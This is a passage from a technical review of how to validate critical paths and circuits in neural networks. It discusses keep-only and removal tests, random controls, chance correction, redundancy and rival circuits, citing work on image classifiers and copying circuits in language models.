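When Xie and colleagues removed the narrowest paths they tested, 89.3 per cent of predictions changed in the digit classifier SADL-1 and 100 per cent changed in the CIFAR-10 version of VGG-16. If a network's output no longer depended on the image, about 89 or 90 per cent of its predictions would change, so the SADL-1 result shows only that removing the path stopped the network from classifying digits. Removing a random 9.3 per cent of each layer might have done the same. The VGG-16 rate is ten points above this chance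 level, so losing information about the image can't by itself explain it.

The last ten points may simply reflect how the units were chosen, however. Each image's path consisted of units that supported the predicted class, so the choice of units to remove already depended on the original prediction. One could check how much this matters by removing the path for a dog image while the network classifies a cat image. If few predictions change, the effect of a path is specific to its class, but if about 90 per cent change, most of the effect is general damage, and using the image's own path accounts only for the remaining changes.

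Chance also affects the keep-only test, especially when the decision is yes or no. Zhang corrects for it with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a model outputs "yes" for 10 images out of 100, and a circuit outputs "no" for all of them. They agree on 90 images, but chance agreement is also 90 per cent, so κ is 0. Correcting for chance agreement changed one of Zhang's comparisons. The circuits of one heavily pruned transformer took up 14.2 per cent of the units when they had to match the model in raw agreement, and 15.9 per cent when they had to match it in κ. That transformer often fails to recognise the class, so a circuit with few units can agree with it by outputting "no".

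### Random sets of the same size

Zhang compared each class circuit with random circuits that had the same number of units at every location. The trained circuits agreed with their models on about 90 per cent of the evaluation images, and the random ones on at most 67.9 per cent. The random circuits' best result may be no better than giving the same answer for every image. Half of the evaluation images belonged to the class, and the most heavily pruned models were right about 62 per cent of the time, so they assigned roughly 31 images in 100 to the class. A circuit that never assigned an image to the class would agree with them on the other 69.

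Each of the 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* beat all 100 of its random controls, which a random draw would do only about 1 per cent of the time. The controls had the same number of edges as the circuits, but they were drawn from the whole network without matching by layer or requiring the edges to connect, so many may have had no working route from input to output. A gradient-based ranking with the same number of edges was a more demanding rival. In all but the smallest model, it recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for the search. The circuits are clearly better than a sensible ranking at the keep-only test, but the search had optimised for that test.

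The same experiments show that a path can include more than its listed edges. A test can keep only the selected edges, or it can keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. The second rule raised the accuracy of a core set of edges by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Tests that keep whole convolutional channels always work like the second rule, because a kept channel passes its output to every kept channel in the next layer.

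Avranas and Kountouris (2022), in *Towards Disentangling Information Paths with Coded ResNeXt*, could make a cleaner comparison because they designed the paths themselves. They modified ResNeXt, a residual network in which each block adds up the outputs of several parallel branches. Before training, they assigned each class its own combination of branches in the later blocks, ignoring what the classes looked like. During training, a penalty pushed the outputs of the other branches towards zero on images of that class. In the last stage of the CIFAR-10 network, each class uses 3 of the 10 branches in every block.

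They then removed branches at random from a single block, choosing either from those assigned to the image's class or from the others. Accuracy fell as they removed more assigned branches, but it tended to rise when they removed unassigned ones. This comparison is less demanding than it looks, because training had already pushed the unassigned branches close to zero and setting them to exactly zero could do little harm. The result confirms that training produced the intended paths.

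Random controls in ordinary ReLU networks can overstate a path's importance. A random set includes silent units, whose removal changes nothing under zero ablation, while a path chosen by contribution includes only active ones. Removing the path would therefore do more damage than removing the random set, even if the path's units were no more important than other active units. A fairer random set would contain as many active units in each layer as the path does.

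Avranas and Kountouris report more informative keep-only results. For each CIFAR-10 class, they kept only the branches assigned to it, which left 38 per cent of the parameters, and used the class score to decide whether an image belonged to the class. On average, 93 per cent of the yes answers were right, and the classifiers found 77 per cent of the images in their class. When they did the same with an ordinary ResNeXt, 13 per cent of the yes answers were right, barely better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

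Ordinary training had not tied those branches to the class, so this works much like a random set with the right number of branches in each block. It shows that 38 per cent of the parameters is not enough by itself. A search might still find a better set of branches in the ordinary network.

Even a designed path can fail. When Avranas and Kountouris concatenated the branch outputs instead of adding them, fewer than 20 per cent of the yes answers were right. They suggest that later blocks could then detect which branches were inactive and use that information, which would make the inactive branches part of how the network recognised the class.

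### Removing units one at a time

A path can outperform every random set and still contain units it doesn't need. In the three-unit network, {h1, h2} passed both tests although h2 had no effect on the decision. An experimenter can find unneeded units by keeping only the path, removing one of its units at a time and checking whether the result changes.

With graded scores, almost any removal changes the result a little, so the experimenter needs a standard for what counts as a real change. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) sets one by adding random edges to the circuit to make an "inflated" circuit. Removing an added edge shows how much the score changes when an edge doesn't belong, and the test compares that change with the change from removing each original edge. It also corrects for the number of edges tested. Without a correction, testing 570 useless channels (about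 as many as a routing path has in VGG-16) at the 5 per cent level would make 28 or 29 of them look necessary on average.

The paper proposes two more tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit should perform as well as the full model on random inputs from the task. In the independence test, the complement's performance should have no statistical relation to the full model's, which is stricter than requiring the complement to predict wrongly. Suppose the full model scores the right answer above the wrong one by margins of 4, 3, 2 and 1 on four prompts, and the complement's margins are −1, −2, −3 and −4. The complement gets every prompt wrong, so the circuit passes the removal test. But the complement does better on the prompts where the full model does better, which suggests that the circuit omits something relevant. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites this work for the finding that many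 published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

Removing single units misses redundancy, since each of two interchangeable units looks unnecessary while the other is present. Permanently deleting units one by one avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the order. Suppose three units add 6, 3 and 3 to the score of A, and B has a constant score of 5. Deleting the 6 first leaves the two 3s, which are both needed to keep A above B. Deleting the 3s first leaves only the 6. Both paths are minimal, in that no unit can be spared, but only the second is the smallest possible.

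Finding the smallest path for certain is much harder. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many such problems, including searches for the smallest sufficient or necessary circuit, are computationally intractable in general. Allowing approximate answers often doesn't help. Published path sizes are therefore best read as upper bounds on the smallest possible size. For example, Zhang's circuits used about 15 per cent of the units. Doubling the penalty on size produced circuits that matched the model equally well but used 7.3 percentage points fewer units than trimmed versions of the original circuits.

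### Testing a path on other images

Bau and colleagues used held-out images to test their ranked units. The same kind of test works for a class path but not for a path made for a single image. Xie and colleagues report similar trends on test images, but each image has its own path, so this result checks their settings rather than any particular path.

Testing a path on new images doesn't show whether it follows the network's own rule. Zhang trained circuits to answer with a target class when the picture showed an unrelated class, which the model itself doesn't do. Using 19.0 per cent of the units, these circuits reached 92.9 per cent accuracy on held-out images. Circuits trained on random labels, which contain no rule to learn, stayed near chance at 52.5 per cent. The search had therefore built a new rule that generalised from the model's parts, rather than just memorising its training images.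 The search for Zhang's main circuits, which copy the model's own decisions, doesn't reward new rules, but these circuits may still reach those decisions in a different way from the model.

Applying a path to other images can show whether it is specific to its class. A path from one picture of a cat should work on other pictures of cats if it reflects how the network recognises cats. When the input is a dog, the network should not still output "cat" with only the cat path kept, and removing that path should impair recognition of the dog less than removing the dog's path.

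A path's failure on other images of the same class is harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues grouped the paths within each class of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. Paths from different groups of the same class shared 32 per cent of their combined units, no more than paths from different classes did. A path from one cat image may therefore fail on another cat image because the two images' paths belong to different groups.

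Zhang used other classes' circuits and random sets as controls in a test that repairs a pruned network. One-shot pruning set 70 per cent of a vision transformer's weights to zero, which made it worse at recognising many classes. For each class, Zhang put back some of the missing weights and measured how much of the lost log-probability returned. Putting back weights between units of the class's own circuit recovered 93 per cent of the lost log-probability after one pruning method and 81 per cent after another. Putting back the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, or from random sets with the same number of units at each location, recovered at most 42 per cent. The class's own circuit did better than each control in at least 98 of the 100 classes.

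Accuracy on the American alligator, the class with the largest loss, fell from 92 to 48 per cent after pruning and returned to 92 per cent when the class's own circuit was restored. A repair could also raise accuracy on alligators by making the network label every image an alligator. Zhang therefore checked images of other classes. Restoring a class's own circuit raised the share of these images assigned to that class by only 0.1 percentage points, while restoring weights chosen by their gradients in the pruned model raised it by 60 to 88 points.

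Some of the circuits' advantage comes from properties that are easier to measure than circuit membership. Repairing the network with weights chosen by their size and the strength of their inputs on images of the class undid 65 per cent of the damage from the first pruning method, compared with 95 per cent for a new sample from the circuit. The difference is good evidence that the circuits contain something the class depends on. Because the repaired network still has all its units, the test needs no replacement values, but it also can't show that a circuit would work alone.

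### Several paths can pass both tests

None of these controls shows that a path is the only one that would pass. Suppose three units each add 2 to the score of class A, and class B has a constant score of 3. If only two of the units are kept, A scores 4 and the network still predicts A. If two are removed, A scores 2 and the network predicts B. All three possible pairs therefore pass both tests, and both units in each pair are needed. If the network also has 1,000 units that affect neither score, random pairs will almost never pass, even though three different pairs do.

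Such rivals are common in networks small enough to search completely. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical functions and listed every valid explanation. They found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. The number of explanations grew dramatically with network size.

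Larger networks show the same pattern. Repeating one of Zhang's extractions gave circuits of similar size that shared only 65 per cent of their combined units. Drori also found differences between the circuits from separate pruning runs, although many of those circuits behaved differently on new prompts.

The 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* come from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. Each sequence contained five words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and the model had to give the sixth. There were five conditions. Four used words from different frequency ranges, from rarer to more common, and the fifth was mixed. The researchers extracted three circuits for each condition in each model.

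| Parameters | Edges in the circuit (%) | Overlap of repeated extractions (%) | Circuit accuracy recovered by edges found in all five conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 30.9 | 79.5 | 71.4 |
| 160 million | 12.3 | 58.9 | 66.9 |
| 410 million | 4.4 | 44.6 | 53.3 |
| 1 billion | 9.1 | 47.8 | 44.7 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.8 | 38.5 | 13.7 |

Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In the largest model, two circuits for the same condition had an overlap below 40 per cent. Across the models, such circuits still did about equally well on each other's test data, with accuracy between 99.0 and 101.7 per cent of what the original circuit achieved on its own data.

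Two rival paths that each pass both the keep-only and removal tests must share at least one unit, provided that adding units to a set that passes the keep-only test never makes it fail. If the paths shared no units, removing the first would leave all of the second in place, so the prediction would survive and the first path would fail the removal test.

Rival paths can overlap with one another without all sharing the same part. In the example with three units, any two pairs share a unit, but no unit is in all three. The largest language model resembles this case. Edges found in all five conditions alone recovered only 13.7 per cent of the circuits' accuracy, but adding the edges found in three or four of the conditions recovered nearly all of it.

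### Different mechanisms or variants of one

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that its circuits are variants of a single mechanism. Some edges appeared in the circuits of only one word-frequency range, but adding them to the common core raised accuracy on the other ranges by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own. This is evidence against special machinery for rare or common words. About nine in ten of these edges appeared in only one of the three repeated extractions. Attention heads known to carry out copying were concentrated in the common core.

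Evidence from the intact models also suggests that they represent the answer in the same way for rare and common words. The researchers copied the internal state at the last word from a prompt in one frequency range into a prompt in another. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the copied state at least 94 per cent of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same range.

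The researchers trained small transformers on two rules to check that their method could detect different mechanisms. The model had to either copy an answer from the prompt or look it up in a memorised table, depending on the first token. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 per cent, and circuits for different rules by 21 per cent. Components specific to one rule did not help with the other.

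This control is weaker than it seems, because the two rules require different answers. A copying circuit should fail at the table whatever method one uses to find it. Distinguishing two ways of reaching the same answer is harder, and a transfer test that compares only outputs could not do it. In the exclusive-or network of Hadad and colleagues, for example, both rival sets would transfer perfectly, although one carries the answer directly and the other has to compute it.

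The example in which any two of three equal units suffice supports the opposite reading. If the three units detect the same feature, the rival pairs are interchangeable samples of one mechanism rather than competing explanations. Both kinds of case are possible, and passing the keep-only and removal tests does not distinguish them. The difference depends on what the units respond to and whether the intact network uses them together or only one at a time.

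For the copying task, the evidence favours variants of one mechanism, mainly because the heads with a known role keep reappearing and the internal states of the intact models are interchangeable. The researchers consider it unproven whether the models also contain several independent routes, and say that settling this would take targeted ablations of several circuits. Even if there is only one mechanism, the tests do not identify a unique list of units, although a critical path is usually presented as such a list.

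When several paths are sufficient, a scoring method that returns the same one on every run leaves the others unreported. Removing units one at a time from the intact network is more useful. If adding units to a sufficient set never makes it fail, a unit belongs to every sufficient path exactly when removing that unit alone changes the prediction. This test takes one run per unit, which is far less computation than listing the paths.

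The SADL-2 results suggest that such units are rare in at least one image classifier. For most images, no single fifth of the path was necessary, so under the same assumption no single unit on the path was necessary either.
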